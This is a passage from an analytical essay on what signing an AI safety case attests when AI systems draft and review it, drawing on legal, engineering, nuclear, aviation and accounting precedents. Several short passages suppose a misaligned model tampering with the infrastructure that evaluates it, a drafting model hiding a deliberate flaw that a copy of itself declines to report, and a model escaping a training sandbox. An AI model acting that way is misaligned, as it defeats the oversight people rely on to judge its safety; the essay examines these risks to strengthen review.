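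Signing when no one fully understands the model is not always wrong, but signing an unrestricted approval usually is. The vice president could have approved the model for drafting documents and barred it from any equipment that protects people's lives until there was some evidence about how it behaves around safeguards. If it had then spoiled some documents, calling her reckless would be harsh. Instead, she let it control a chemical plant. Her sincere estimate of one in a thousand does little to excuse her, because she had nothing to base it on.

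This solution depends on the restrictions working. If the danger is that the model might escape during training, limiting who can use it afterwards doesn't help, and she has to ask whether the sandbox would contain a model whose behavior nobody can predict. If nobody knows, and the harm could be very great, the argument for refusing to sign is hard to rebut.

### What this does to premise 1

Park was liable because he had the power to correct the problem, whether or not he could have judged the state of a warehouse in another city. So the sceptic's premise 1, that a signature makes someone accountable only if they could judge whether the safety case is sound, is false as a claim about legal liability.

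The sceptic can reply that he had more in mind than a $50 fine, since accountability also includes explaining the decision. But the vice president who learned that no one knows can explain hers. She judged the safety case unsound because it hadn't shown the model to be safe, and she could make that judgement without knowing whether the model was safe.

Premise 1 is therefore plausible only if being able to judge a safety case includes being able to see that part of it has no support. That reading helps the sceptic less, because under premise 2 judging the case requires following how the developer built the model, whereas here one question and an honest answer were enough to reveal the missing support.

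The sceptic still has a point about the vice president whose colleague reassured her. She asked the right question, got a false answer and couldn't check it. Her signature obliges her to explain why she trusted him, but it would be unfair to blame her as if she had judged the case herself. The other vice president learned the truth only because, in that version, the head of training was willing to say that he didn't know.

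## What a signature attests when AI drafts and reviews the safety case

The head of training had looked into the question himself, so he could admit that he didn't know the answer. If one AI agent had drafted the safety case and another had reviewed it, the vice president would still have been asked to sign it, but she might have found nobody who had thought about that claim.

### Four things a signer may mean

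Someone who signs a safety case may be making any of four statements:

- "I wrote this." She worked out the argument and chose the words.
- "I checked this." She compared the claims with something outside the document, such as the test records.
- "I adopt this as my own judgement." She believes the conclusion and will defend it as if she had reached it alone.
- "I accept the risk." She agrees to go ahead and will answer for the result.

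At the nuclear station, an author, a reviewer and a manager divide these statements between them when they sign for a new cooling pump. In the past, though, a signer who could make one statement could usually make others too. Writing the document was hard enough that the author usually checked the figures and formed an opinion of the argument. A reviewer who reworked the calculations also formed one, so the manager accepted the risk knowing that at least two people believed the argument.

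Now suppose agents draft and review the safety case overnight for the vice president's training run. An engineer skims it in an afternoon, the vice president reads the summary, and both sign. Neither can truthfully say "I wrote this". The engineer can say "I checked this" only about the few pages he compared with the records. Both may sincerely believe the conclusion, but neither could defend it for long. Only "I accept the risk" is still fully true, because accepting a risk requires authority but not knowledge. The signatures look the same as those for the pump, and a reader will probably assume they mean as much.

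### Lawyers who signed for cases that didn't exist

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs and files a document certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis, but she doesn't certify that she wrote it.

In *Mata v Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a court filing, and a colleague signed it without reading any of the cases it cited, several of which ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for copies, the first lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases and submitted the result. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. A lawyer may sign a colleague's work, but the lawyer who signed this filing had made no inquiry into whether it was sound.

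The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a trainee barrister had signed a claim against a London council that relied on five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI, and the court never established where they came from. The law centre that had hired her didn't check barristers' citations. When the council's solicitor complained, the barrister drafted a dismissive reply. The solicitor supervising the case adopted her judgement without checking anything, and told a paralegal to change "I" to "we" and send the reply. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

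In the other case, a businessman suing a bank for £89.4 million did his own legal research, partly with AI, and his solicitor included it in a witness statement. Of the 45 citations given to the court, 18 were to cases that didn't exist, including one attributed to the judge hearing the case. The solicitor plainly hadn't meant to deceive her, but the High Court called his failure to check "lamentable" and referred him to his regulator.

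The judges compared using AI for research to relying on a trainee. A lawyer may do either if she checks the result against an authoritative source, such as the official database of judgments. The judges doubted that asking an AI tool about weaknesses in its own answer helps much. They also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and warned that courts would ask in future whether those heads had done so. An AI company's chief executive would face a similar question if he had given the vice president only one afternoon to read a safety case.

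The comparison with lawyers helps less in deciding what counts as checking. Anyone can find out in a few minutes whether a court case exists. The engineer can likewise confirm that every test in the safety case took place and that the figures match, and he would have no excuse for skipping this. But he can't look up whether the tests would have exposed a dangerous model.

### What an engineer's seal requires

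In the United States, a licensed engineer may put her seal on plans for a structure such as a bridge only if she was in "responsible charge" of the work, meaning that she directed it and had the authority to change or reject it as it developed. This standard is stricter than Rule 11's, because an engineer who only checks the finished plans was not in charge of the work.

The engineering bodies have mostly applied the old rule to AI. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) leaves responsibility for the final decision with the engineer. NCEES, the American council of licensing boards, adopted a position in 2025 that licensed engineers must check AI output independently and mustn't use AI to work outside their competence. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passes this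 position on to the state's engineers but states that it isn't yet law there.

The North Carolina licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) are stricter. They require the engineer to control the data that goes into the AI system, to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, and to be able to reproduce the output without AI.

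That is reasonable for a steel beam. If a beam rests on supports at each end and carries an even load of *w* per metre over a length *L*, the greatest bending moment is *wL*²/8. With 10 kilonewtons per metre over 6 metres, that comes to 45 kilonewton-metres. An engineer who sees 4.5 in an AI-written calculation will know it is wrong and can correct it by hand.

Engineers applying the same standard to a frontier safety case could reproduce the claim that monitors catch 99% of staged escape attempts, by staging some themselves, but nobody could reproduce the claim that training on several million tasks, in a mix that changed hourly, taught the model nothing dangerous. A strict reading of the North Carolina rule would therefore forbid anyone from sealing a safety case that contains the second claim. That seems too strict as a general rule for AI, but the rule is a useful test of which claims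 an engineer may sign.

### A nuclear licence chapter in a day

Nuclear engineers have begun to test AI drafting on the kind of documents that AI safety cases borrowed heavily from. In 2026 the US Department of Energy announced that an AI tool from the company Everstar had written a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in about a day. A team would normally need four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). Experts had written the tool's step-by-step instructions and the safety documents it worked from, which covered a generic gas-cooled reactor and related facilities. The tool cited its sources. An expert reviewer thought the chapter was about what one would expect of "a Revision 0 document", or first draft.

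The tool sometimes confused safety limits with operating ranges. Suppose a coolant normally runs between 600 and 700 degrees and must never exceed 850. A draft that gives 850 as the top of the normal range would let operators run the reactor with no safety margin. Someone who checked only that each number appears in its source would approve the draft, because 850 does appear there.

The department wants AI to write drafts and experts to refine and review them. But AI would also do part of the checking. Fission Stack's *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?* points out that the department's announcement mentions "a reviewing agent" that will compare AI-written documents with the regulator's guidance and judge whether they are ready to submit.

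Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf had objected to such plans in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that is critical of the AI industry and employs Khlaaf as its head AI scientist. Some of their objections concern accuracy, and they cite a test in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of the short factual questions correctly. This is weak evidence against the Everstar tool, because the tested models were much older and Everstar's model could consult its sources.

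Their main objection would apply even if the tool made no mistakes. They argue that the document is only a means to ensure that the people responsible for a reactor's risks understand and control them. One use Microsoft proposes is asking a model to explain a diagram from a licence application, and they reply that anyone who needed to ask wouldn't be qualified to work on the application. They also expect reviewers to trust convincing text too readily, and think that a review careful enough to prevent this might take longer than writing the document. If an expert needed five weeks to review the 208 pages properly, the department would have saved little or nothing.

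The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban, but the argument about understanding doesn't justify going that far. In the Everstar trial, people had already done the safety analysis behind the chapter, so they lost little by having AI summarize it. The argument is stronger when AI does the analysis too. Bloomfield's *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (2025) distinguishes people who write good safety cases because they struggle from people who do so despite struggling. Only the first group would lose something by letting AI do the work.

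### How good AI-written safety arguments are

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that language models can do this work. They found 14 publications, eight of which tried to measure how well the models did. Some of these tested a model's knowledge of the notation safety engineers use, although the answers are in manuals online. Others tested whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one, the model looked for defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and completely identified more than half of the defeaters people had found.

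Graydon and Lehman weren't persuaded, because the human examples were older than the models and may have been in their training data, and most were small academic exercises, far simpler than a real safety case. Models have improved a great deal since, so this evidence doesn't show what a 2026 model can write. But better models don't resolve Graydon and Lehman's other objection, which is that supervising AI-written arguments is a different task from writing them and nobody had studied how well people do the supervising.

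Later experiments suggest that a draft's style is a poor guide to its quality. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared AI-written systems engineering documents with experts' versions. The wording was very similar, but the AI versions set requirements too early, specified too much, and contained unsupported estimates. A signatory who judged the documents by how expert they sounded would have accepted those estimates.

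*ARGOS* (2026) tested several methods of using AI to generate dangerous scenarios for robots. Three people with backgrounds in safety-critical systems rated 108 of the results without knowing which method had produced them. One common method produced long, orderly accounts that the reviewers labelled "Correct Nonsense". For a robot delivering hot water, it mentioned the risk of slipping six times. *ARGOS*'s own method did better and found, for instance, that an emergency stop could itself create a hazard with the water. AI can therefore contribute real insights to a safety case. But AI judges scored the scenarios about 1.5 points higher than the people did, which is a reason to worry about letting one model grade another's safety argument.

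In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review whole safety cases against formal criteria. The models were useful assistants, but they sometimes made things up or gave advice too general to act on, so Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

### Whether people notice mistakes in a fluent draft

Medicine has better evidence on this than safety engineering because doctors already use AI to draft messages and notes. The PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors each dealt with 18 messages from imaginary patients. Every message came with an AI draft that the doctors could edit before sending, and four of the drafts contained errors.

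The 20 doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing a word. Between 13 and 15 of them failed to deal properly with any given error, according to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that only one doctor sent no faulty replies. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. They were qualified and were reviewing short messages in their own field, and each was the only human check.

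Other results are more encouraging. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts of hospital discharge notes. Only one draft contained a fabrication, a splint that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. One error is very little evidence, but the doctors may have found it easy to spot because they knew what had happened to the patient. The vice president rarely knows that much about what happened in a training run.

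*For the record*, a review of automated clinical notes, reports that human editing cut the share of speech-recognition notes with significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech-recognition errors are often obvious gibberish, and a plausible false sentence is harder to notice. According to the review, omissions are particularly hard to spot, since the reader has to think of what isn't there. This matters for safety cases because their worst fault may be leaving out a hazard that nobody thought of.

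### What developers disclose about their own models

Frontier developers have begun using models to help assess the safety of those same models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on the model's abilities and safety tests, acknowledges that the company used the model under time pressure to debug the software that was evaluating it. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on the card, quotes Anthropic's warning that a misaligned model "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

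Two months later, Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, review its alignment assessment of Opus 4.7, and published the model's comments. The model noted that the evaluation had been done under time pressure and that some questions remained unanswered. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a review that wasn't flattering. But readers of an AI review still need to know what the reviewer could see and whether anyone had to act on its comments.

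Anthropic has also tested its models for favouritism by telling them that Claude had written a transcript and measuring whether their ratings rose. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, the bias was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but larger for some other Claude models. This is reassuring about favouritism, but an impartial reviewer can still miss flaws, and may be most likely to miss the ones the author missed.

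Disclosures like these at least let outsiders ask sensible questions about the process. The most important questions for the vice president would be which tests the model worked on and who inspected its changes. If Opus 4.6 repaired a broken test, for example, "I checked this" should mean that a person looked at the repair as well as the new score.

### How much a second AI reviewer adds

Suppose a safety case contains 100 flaws and an AI reviewer misses 10 of them. A second AI reviewer also misses 10% of the flaws it checks for. If its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, it will catch nine of the remaining ten, so the two reviews together will miss 1%.

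But the second reviewer may find the same flaws hard to detect. If the first reviewer misses 10 flaws out of 100 and the second misses 80% of those, eight still get through. The vice president then has two clean reports instead of one, though the second review caught only two more flaws.

She can't detect this from the reviewers' individual records. In the bad case, the second reviewer might miss eight of the ten flaws that the first one missed and two of the 90 that it caught. That makes ten misses, the same as in the good case. Each reviewer catches 90% of the flaws in both cases, so she has to know how often they miss the same flaws.

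In the bad case, the correlation between the two reviewers' misses is about 0.78, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Correlations between human forecasters' errors usually range from 0.1 to 0.3. Two human reviewers whose misses had a correlation of 0.2 would together let through about 2.8% of the flaws. Forecasting errors differ from overlooked flaws, and the models were old, so these figures show only that the 80% assumption isn't far-fetched.

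Newer models won't necessarily be more independent reviewers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer or with the same architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grew more similar as their abilities improved. A newer model may therefore miss fewer flaws than its predecessor did, but a second model may also catch a smaller share of the flaws the first one missed.

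Reviewers also need something outside the document to compare it with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer given only code, with no separate statement of what the code should do, can check the code only against itself. A reviewer that sees only the safety case has the same problem. It can notice when two chapters contradict each other, but not when both make the same mistake about the sandbox.

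An AI review can also appear to check a safety case against the evidence without doing so. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers planted errors in a table of facts taken from ten publications and asked a model to verify it. The model approved nine of ten false publication dates. It also approved 40 entries that the researchers had put in the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers for them. Current models would probably do better, but the vice president should still have someone open a few of the cited pages.

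A developer can measure how often two reviewers miss the same flaws by planting some. If it plants 200 and the first reviewer misses 20, it can check how many of those 20 the second catches. About 18 would suggest that the reviewers are independent, and about four would suggest that they miss mostly the same flaws. With only 20 planted flaws, the first reviewer would miss about two, which is too few for a useful estimate. The test may also be too easy if the planted flaws stand out. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) had a model insert contradictions into scientific papers, and human raters judged that 34% of a sample of them didn't fit the surrounding text. AI review systems still did relatively poorly at finding the contradictions.

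After an AI has reviewed a safety case, a second reviewer with different weaknesses can be more useful than a more accurate one that shares the AI's. If a human expert misses 30% of flaws but her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, only 3% get past both, compared with 8% for the two AI systems. However, she has to read the safety case before she sees the AI's verdict, or her mistakes may start to match the AI's. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong.

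Testing a reviewer with planted flaws can't show whether it is hiding something. If a misaligned model drafts the safety case and a copy of it does the review, the copy might report every planted flaw but not the one the drafting model left on purpose. Before relying on two AI reviews, the vice president should ask which models did them, what each could see besides the draft, whether either helped build the system under review, and how often they missed the same flaws in a test. If nobody can tell her, she should count the two reviews as one.

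## Whether personal liability discourages candour about what is not understood

Suppose the vice president learns that copies of one model wrote both reviews of her safety case. She doubts that anyone has really checked the claim that the sandbox will hold. She can write this doubt into the safety case before she signs it, or sign and say nothing. If the law made her personally liable for accidents, would she be more likely to write it down?

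People who favour personal liability expect an executive who could lose her career if a sandbox failed to ask harder questions, such as who tested it. A report by the aviation safety network GAIN quotes a general form of this argument from the notes to the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law. The argument is that people who know they can be punished for carelessness have an extra motive to take care and to draw on their experience before they act.

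Opponents of personal liability expect it to make the person who signs a safety case careful about what she writes. A signed doubt is the best evidence an investigator could find that she knew about the risk, and it could turn a case of negligence into one of recklessness. Supporters, who expect liability to make her ask better questions, may also be right. She could ask excellent questions by phone and leave the answers out of the safety case.

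### What a written doubt costs the person who writes it

An example with invented numbers shows when each side is right. Suppose being found at fault would do her 100 units of harm, including harm to her job and reputation.

If she says nothing, there is a 2% chance of an accident. If one happens, investigators who don't know about her doubt have a 30% chance of finding her at fault. Her expected penalty is 0.02 × 0.30 × 100, or 0.6.

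If she records the doubt, engineers check the sandbox again and the chance of an accident falls to 1%. But if there is an accident anyway, investigators will read her note, and the chance that they find her at fault rises to 80%. Her expected loss from being blamed is therefore 0.8. Delaying the run adds another 0.3 because it annoys her colleagues and misses a target, so the total is 1.1. If she stays silent, her expected loss is about half as large, but the risk to everyone else doubles.

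If the law protects recorded doubts, so that the 80% falls to 10%, her expected loss from recording the doubt is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and she should write it down.

Bigger penalties don't help by themselves. If the penalty for being found at fault were 1,000 instead of 100, her expected loss would be 6 if she stayed silent and 8.3 if she raised a doubt without protection, so she would have more reason to keep quiet than before. With protection, the larger penalty does help, because her expected loss from raising the doubt would be only 1.3. With no penalty at all, she would lose nothing by staying silent and would avoid the delay. Protection for doubts therefore works only if there is still a serious penalty for silence, which with these numbers has to be above 60.

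The chance of getting caught matters a great deal. If investigators would find a silent signatory at fault more than 55% of the time, the signatory would lose less by recording the doubt, even without protection. Supporters of liability presumably have a rate like this in mind, and it might be realistic at a company that logs every question an executive asks. Protection also has to be strong, because reducing the 80% to 40% would leave the expected loss from recording a doubt at 0.7, still more than from staying silent.

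The calculation does not include her conscience. If she would mind causing an accident at least half as much as being blamed for one, she has enough reason to record the doubt even without legal protection. Many people probably would mind that much, but the law would then be hardest on the most conscientious signatories.

### What happened when Denmark protected pilots and controllers

An air traffic controller who lets two aircraft get too close faces a similar choice. If he reports the incident, other people can learn from it, but he may be punished.

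In 1997 the Danish aviation regulator had to reveal the contents of its incident reports under the freedom of information act. By 1998 the number of reports was half what it had been in 1996, according to Christensen's presentation for the regulator, *Learning from Incidents* (2007). In 2000 the regulator, the air traffic control service and professional bodies raised concerns that fear of sanctions was stopping people from reporting cases of aircraft getting too close to each other, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024).

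In 2001, the Danish parliament changed the law so that pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports have to report incidents and can be fined if they don't. In return, nobody may prosecute or discipline them on the basis of a report they file within 72 hours, and it is an offence to reveal who filed it. The law doesn't protect people who were grossly negligent, drunk or on drugs, and it doesn't cover accidents.

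Reports from Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to GAIN. Other reports increased less. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, gives a rise of over 75% in reports on flight operations and a total of 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002.

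Since reporting became compulsory and protected at the same time, these figures can't show how much of the increase came from the protection. The drop in 1998 is better evidence that people stop reporting when they feel exposed. In a similar case in the Netherlands, a Delta airliner abandoned its take-off at Schiphol in 1998 because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Three controllers stood trial, and the court found that they were not free of blame but didn't punish them. According to the journalist Julian Moxon, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, attributed a 50% fall in reporting to the prosecution.

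The Danish regulator used the reports it received, though more reports don't necessarily mean safer flying. It found that most cases of private pilots straying onto runways happened at one airport, which had a complicated layout and many training flights. It ran a campaign, and reported cases among private pilots fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. Pilots had probably not just stopped reporting, because the total number of reports averaged about 3,700 a year.

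Christensen notes that the first American reporting system followed a crash near Washington in December 1974 that killed 92 people. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, though it may still record the violation.

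The controller reports something that is over and usually did no harm, whereas the vice president, as a signatory, has a doubt about a decision she hasn't made yet. His report can stay confidential and still be useful as one of thousands, but hers has to reach the people who are about to start the run. The Danish immunity also wouldn't protect her when she would need it most, because it doesn't apply to accidents. Aviation provides good evidence that fear suppresses reports, but much less evidence about what would happen if someone recorded a doubt, went ahead, and caused a disaster.

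### What happened to companies that admitted weak controls

Accounting is a closer comparison, because the executives who sign are vouching for other people's work. Besides certifying their accounts, American companies have to report on their internal controls under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Internal controls are procedures meant to keep mistakes and fraud out of the accounts, such as requiring two people to approve a payment.

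The Sarbanes-Oxley Act did bring weaknesses into the open. Between August 2002 and November 2004, 261 companies disclosed at least one serious weakness in their controls. But Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts because of weak controls, and found that only a minority had admitted the weakness at the time. That proportion fell over the years, and companies that needed to raise money from outside were less likely to admit a weakness. Some of the companies that reported none may have been unaware of their weaknesses rather than unwilling to disclose them.

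In 2015 Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu studied what happened to such companies after the correction. According to Global Compliance News (2015), companies that had disclosed their weaknesses on time were generally more likely to be penalised, while those that had failed to disclose them were not. The researchers suggest that managers who had disclosed a weakness couldn't plausibly claim not to have known about it.

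This is the gap between the 30% and the 80% in the vice president's case, although the real gap may be smaller. The researchers looked only at companies that had to correct their accounts, so they left out any company that disclosed a weakness, fixed it and never had to make a correction. Such a company may have benefited greatly from its candour. The companies in the sample that disclosed weaknesses may also have had worse ones to begin with.

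The three researchers want stricter enforcement against companies that stay silent, according to the American Accounting Association. In the vice president's case, that means raising the 30% instead of lowering the 80%. They concede that this would be difficult because judging controls is partly a matter of opinion. Proving that an executive had a doubt about a sandbox and didn't write it down would be even harder.

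### The argument that records protect the people who keep them

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are much more optimistic. They argue that thorough documentation of safety work lowers the liability of responsible AI developers, because courts judge negligence by whether a developer behaved reasonably, and a developer with good records can show that it did. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make it easier to insure. Their cautionary example is Japan's nuclear industry, where governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

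This is compatible with the accounting study, because a record helps someone who acted on it. Suppose the safety case contains the vice president's doubt, followed by a report from two engineers who spent a week attacking the sandbox and repaired the flaws they found. Her chance of being found at fault after an accident might then be 25% instead of 80%. Her expected loss from recording the doubt would be 0.55, slightly less than from staying silent, even without any special protection. If the safety case contains the doubt but no response to it, 80% seems realistic.

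Kierans and colleagues are mostly concerned with companies, however, and a company benefits from good records in ways its executives don't. The company might pay less for insurance on every run, while an executive still has to worry about being held personally responsible for the one that goes wrong.

Kierans and colleagues also suggest having a federal body certify developers' practices, with limits on liability as an incentive to take part. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of American nuclear operators. A general cap would do little for candour, because it would also protect developers that kept quiet about their doubts. A cap could help if developers had to record their doubts and decisions to qualify for it. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that capping liability doesn't limit the harm.

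### What people at AI companies risk by speaking up

The main AI statutes penalise companies, so personal liability may not be what keeps most people at AI companies quiet. Their employers can do more to them, and sooner, than the law can.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said in a 2024 open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI didn't respond to a request for comment. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, the stated reason was that they had mishandled sensitive information. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, an employee who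 keeps notes on what the company doesn't understand may wonder whether those notes count as sensitive.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing severe risks for telling the authorities, or a manager who can deal with the problem, that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But an employee might report only that nobody knows whether a sandbox would hold, and it isn't obvious that such ignorance counts as a specific danger. The law also doesn't protect employees from other people who want to hold them responsible for an accident.

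David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he called its culture "broken". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wants AI companies to have redundant safeguards like those at nuclear plants and airports, and doubts that new rules alone will be enough. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his complaint that releasing models and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures".

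OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

Robinson's complaint is about haste, so his departure isn't evidence that fear of liability keeps doubts out of safety reports. It does suggest that the 0.3 for delay deserves more attention. If the vice president's company is in such a hurry that she loses 1.0 by holding up a run, she loses 1.1 by raising a doubt even when it is fully protected, and she is better off saying nothing. Legislators can change what happens to her after an accident, but only the company can make her loss from delaying a run small.

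### Four ways to make candour cheaper

Legislators could protect recorded doubts, penalise only concealment, make the company liable instead of the signatory, or let her report doubts in confidence to a regulator. The table gives the vice president's expected costs under each of the first three options and under none of them. The costs for the concealment option are based on an assumed 20% chance that investigators could prove, after an accident, that she had hidden a doubt.

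| Rule | Cost of silence | Cost of recording the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Personal liability, no protection | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Personal liability, recorded doubts protected | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Personal liability for concealment only | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Company liability only | 0 | 0.3 |

Penalising only concealment is attractive because an honest signatory has nothing to fear, but the advantage is small and disappears if investigators can prove concealment less than 15% of the time. A signatory can also avoid the penalty by never forming a doubt, so the rule would need a separate duty to ask questions. The Sarbanes-Oxley offence of knowingly certifying a false report has the same loophole.

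If only the company is liable, the vice president is 0.3 better off keeping quiet. The company could change that by rewarding people who delay a run for a good reason. But it might not want to, because it has a similar incentive to keep quiet. Its lawyers know that a doubt recorded in its files could be used against it in court.

The table has no row for confidential reporting because its effect depends too much on what the regulator does with the report. A regulator that heard the same doubt about sandboxes from four developers would know that they shared it, which none of them would know. But the engineers who could repair the vice president's sandbox might never hear about the doubt. Confidentiality would also be harder to keep than in Denmark, which had more than 6,000 licence holders when its system began. Probably only a few executives sign for frontier training runs, so the vice president's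 company could easily guess who had reported.

### Recording a doubt and going ahead anyway

The table, in which protecting recorded doubts looks best, leaves out one of the vice president's options. She could write "nobody has independently checked the sandbox", change nothing, and sign without delay. The chance of an accident stays at 2%, and the chance of being found at fault is only 10%. Her expected cost is 0.2, less than either figure in the row for protecting recorded doubts, and the public is no safer than if she had said nothing. Nimrod XV230 kept flying even though its hazard log recorded the duct fire as an open hazard.

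This is a serious objection to protecting the whole decision, but a law could protect only the note. Investigators couldn't treat the doubt as proof of recklessness, but they could ask what she did about it. If she did nothing, her chance of being found at fault would go back to 80%, and she would lose 1.6 by signing on schedule. She would lose 0.4 by recording the doubt and dealing with it, and 0.6 by staying silent. The Danish law makes a similar distinction. A controller's report can't be used to punish him, but his employer can still retrain him or take him off the job if the report shows that he isn't competent to do it.

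After a disaster, almost any response will look inadequate. If a signatory had responded and hindsight raised her chance of being blamed from 10% to above 30%, she would have been better off keeping quiet. GAIN describes a test proposed by the psychologist James Reason that might help. The test is whether someone equally competent and well motivated could have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. A panel of signatories from other developers could read the vice president's safety case, without being told how the run ended, and say whether they would have approved it.

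But such a panel will clear her if every developer is careless. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case on this problem, in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver and neither did most other tugs. The other tugs' lack of radios was no defence, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved. The panel would therefore also have to consider whether the whole industry had neglected a cheap precaution.

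A signatory whose notes are protected has a reason to write down every doubt. If she lists 300, readers may miss an important one, such as a doubt about the sandbox, on page 40. Requiring a response to each doubt would discourage this, because she would have to find someone competent to answer each one before the run could start.

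## Competence as the ability to judge evidence

The vice president's company has to decide what competence means before it can find someone competent to answer a doubt about the sandbox. British nuclear operators formally recognize competent people as "suitably qualified and experienced persons" (SQEP), but this status certifies less than its name suggests.

### What SQEP status certifies

The standard nuclear licence allows only suitably qualified and experienced people to do work that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, *Training and Assuring Personnel Competence* (2022), applies this to directors and those who write safety cases as well as the people at the controls. A badly conceived document can introduce a weakness that nobody sees until something goes wrong.

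To certify a person for a role, an operator lists its tasks, works out what someone needs to know and be able to do, trains the candidate where she falls short, and assesses her. The certification can be quite narrow. ONR gives the example of an engineer who is competent to work on most instruments but not on guard lines, which are part of the system that shuts the reactor down. His manager has to make sure he doesn't work on guard lines.

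ONR leaves the operator to examine the engineer, and checks whether the operator's assessments are valid, objective and reliable. A valid assessment predicts how well someone will do the real job, whereas an exercise on a simulator may show only that they can operate the simulator. An objective assessment depends as little as possible on the assessor's opinion, and a reliable one would give the same result if repeated. Operators also have to reassess people periodically, because people forget things, pick up bad habits and lose skills they rarely use. An executive who signs for two frontier training runs a year would rarely use her skill in judging evidence.

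The guide also warns of "fault lines" in an organisation where several people have the same gap in competence. If all three people with a veto over a training run come from machine learning and know little about network security, they could all miss a hole in the sandbox.

SQEP status therefore shows that someone can do a particular job, not that she understands a reactor. So a developer that wanted to use it for signatories would have to decide what their job is.

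### Certifying people to judge evidence

A developer could define the job as judging evidence. The vice president would count as competent if she could reliably tell whether the evidence in a safety case supports its claims, even if she couldn't explain how the model was built. The peer reviewer of the cooling pump's safety case already does something like this with someone else's analysis.

If the proposal works, someone can judge the case without following how the developer built the model, so the sceptic's premise 2 is false.

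This ability would be hard to assess validly, because an assessor would need safety cases that experts already know to be sound or unsound. Frontier AI has hardly any, while nuclear power and aviation have decades of them, along with accident reports that explain what was wrong with the bad ones. But people in other fields do certify things they can't explain, and some do it well.

### The person who signs for every batch of medicine

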